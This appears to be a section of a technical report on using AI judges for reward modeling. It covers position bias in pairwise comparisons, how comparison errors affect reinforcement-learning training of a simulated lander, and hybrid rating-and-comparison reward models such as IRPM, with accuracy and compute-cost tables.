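Only comparisons and rankings can be biased by the order in which answers are presented. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and their average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A majority vote needed 11 verdicts, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

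The answer labelled A, which Yagubyan describes as the one shown first, won the majority of trials on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini and 59% with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the first figure was statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret. Yagubyan says the order was random in each trial, yet GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on 8 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. If A meant the answer shown first, the verdicts on those questions can't have depended on what the answers said. It seems more likely that A always referred to the same answer to a given question, in which case the 72% could reflect the quality or style of those answers.

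Yu's experiment provides clearer evidence that order matters. When the descriptions appeared in a different order, the consistency of the rankings was 0.87 for Flash and 0.74 for Flash-Lite, where 1 would mean no change. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their study partly because those models had a pronounced bias towards one position.

The effect of order is easy to control. If a judge picks the first of two equal answers 60% of the time, showing the pair in both orders gives each answer 50% overall. This doubles the number of comparisons and doesn't remove bias toward style, since a judge that favors confident writing will favor it in either position. Tripathi and colleagues found that 35% of verdicts changed even though they had combined both orders.

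### When the judge trains the model

Yu also examined how errors in comparisons affect training. In one experiment, Yu generated comparisons from the simulator's own reward and then made about 25% of them wrong in different ways. The trained lander's average final reward was 262 with correct comparisons, 258 when the errors were concentrated on near-ties, 250 when they came from a preference for whichever attempt came first, and only 70 when they were equally likely on every pair.

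Position errors do little harm here because the order is random, so they favour good and bad actions equally often. They add noise to training but don't bias it. Errors on near-ties also do little harm because the two attempts are almost equally good. Errors spread over all pairs sometimes rank a crash above a landing. A variant of the method that also learned to predict comparisons from the lander's starting positions performed well even with those errors, reaching a final reward of 259.

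A bias towards a style, such as the one towards dark images discussed with Pref-GRPO, would be more harmful because the model can learn to produce that style.

In another experiment, Flash-Lite supplied all the comparisons for training. The lander had to finish on the left half of the pad, a requirement that is not part of the simulator's usual reward. Across five runs, 99% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% when training used the usual reward. But only 27% of attempts landed successfully, compared with 92% for a lander trained on error-free comparisons.

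Yu attributes the poor landings to the comparisons the judge made early in training. An untrained lander crashes almost every time, and the judge identified the better of two similar crashes only 53% of the time. An earlier version did worse, with every attempt in all five runs ending in a crash. Its judge had picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs, but its descriptions of crashes left out speed. The test pairs covered the distinction Yu cared about, but early training consisted almost entirely of other comparisons.

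### Reward models that combine both forms

Developers can use ratings and comparisons together. *HelpSteer2-Preference* got its best result in 2024 from training on both, and later work has combined them in several ways.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs. They fit one output to comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other to ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity using squared error, so both kinds of data shaped the features the outputs shared.

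A 2-billion-parameter model trained on both 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's ratings scored 71.0% on RewardBench with its Bradley-Terry output, compared with 64.2% when that output was trained alone. The rating output improved from 55.8% to 65.4%, and from 66.0% to 79.9% in a 7-billion-parameter model. These are large gains, but the combined model was trained on more data than either separate model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from mixing ratings and comparisons.

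Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 405 answers, and checked the winners with a separate reward model. As the number of answers grew, the winners picked with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model based on the smaller network got worse, while those picked with the combined model kept improving. Averaging two separately trained models was less reliable. In one test on unfamiliar prompts, the average did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the rating model was weak.

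*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses comparisons to train a model that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the other. For example, if the preferred answer is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the other a 6 or a 7, the preferred answer gets the higher rating with probability 0.75, and they tie at 7 the rest of the time.

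Replacing this loss with Bradley-Terry on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered its benchmark results by 1.1% to 2.1%. Using the most likely rating as the score, instead of the average weighted by probability, lowered performance more, by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it caused so many ties. A developer can therefore avoid many ties by using the average, without running any comparisons at the time of use.

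Comparisons don't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms, so the same work adds the labels "bad", "normal" and "good", which correspond to ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. This cut the model's average calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Its average score on four benchmarks fell from 74.2% to 73.9%, which suggests that a more meaningful scale doesn't necessarily improve the model's ranking of answers.

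### A scoring judge trained on pairs

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained a judge that reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. Their training data contained only comparisons. For each pair, the judge wrote four critiques of the preferred answer and four of the other, each with a score. In the best version, the judge earned a reward for each score of the preferred answer that was above the other answer's mean score, and for each score of the other answer that was below the preferred answer's mean.

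For example, suppose the preferred answer gets scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, with a mean of 6.5, and the other gets 5, 6, 6 and 7, with a mean of 6. Training reinforces the 7 and the 8 for the preferred answer, and the 5 and both 6s for the other. For pairs where the human annotators had called one answer "much better", a score had to be an extra point above or below the other answer's mean to be reinforced. Another version kept rewarding wider gaps between the two answers' scores, as the Bradley-Terry loss does, and its training collapsed as the scores drifted to the extremes.

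Song and colleagues trained four kinds of reward model from the same 32-billion-parameter model, on the same 21,000 or so pairs from HelpSteer3, a successor to the HelpSteer2 data:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number, squared error | 70.7% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| Single number, Bradley-Terry | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Written judgement, compares two answers | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |
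| IRPM: written judgement, scores one answer | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |

Bradley-Terry beat squared error, but the data contained preferences rather than ratings of single answers, so this isn't a fair test of learning from ratings. The larger difference is between models that output a number directly and those that first write out their reasoning. Among models that reason first, scoring one answer was nearly as accurate as comparing two. In a test with a smaller model and equal sampling during training, the judge that compared answers was ahead by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

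IRPM gave equal scores to 8.2% of pairs on average across the benchmarks. Scoring each answer eight times and averaging the scores reduced these ties to 0.47% and raised IRPM's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%. The strongest comparing judge with a full set of published results reached 81.8%.

### The price of comparing every pair

The number of answers matters more for AI judges than for people because training a language model can require judging several answers to each of thousands of prompts. With 16 answers, comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 calls to the judge, while scoring each answer takes 16.

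Developers can cut this with a knockout tournament or by comparing every answer with a single reference answer, though either may lose accuracy. One comparing judge in the experiments by Song and colleagues, RRM, matched each of eight answers with four opponents, which took 32 comparisons per prompt instead of IRPM's eight scores. They also measured the time for each stage with the same hardware, using RM-R1 as the comparing judge:

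| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the language model | Reward calculation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| RM-R1, compares two answers | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |
| IRPM, scores one answer | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |

IRPM took longer to train than RM-R1 but 39 hours less overall, and a developer who reuses the reward model would save more time. Bradley-Terry took by far the least time, but its scores come without explanations.

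IRPM needs less computation than RM-R1, and training with it produced a language model that was no worse. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 47.9% to 54.0%. When Song and colleagues used the saved computation to average four scores per answer, accuracy rose to 56.6%, higher than with RM-R1 for the same amount of computation.

Ranking a whole group at once also saves calls. One ranking of eight answers orders all 28 pairs, and in Yu's test it was about as accurate as comparing two answers at a time. But the order of two answers can depend on which others are in the group. When Tripathi and colleagues showed two Llama models three answers and then replaced one answer, the order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases.
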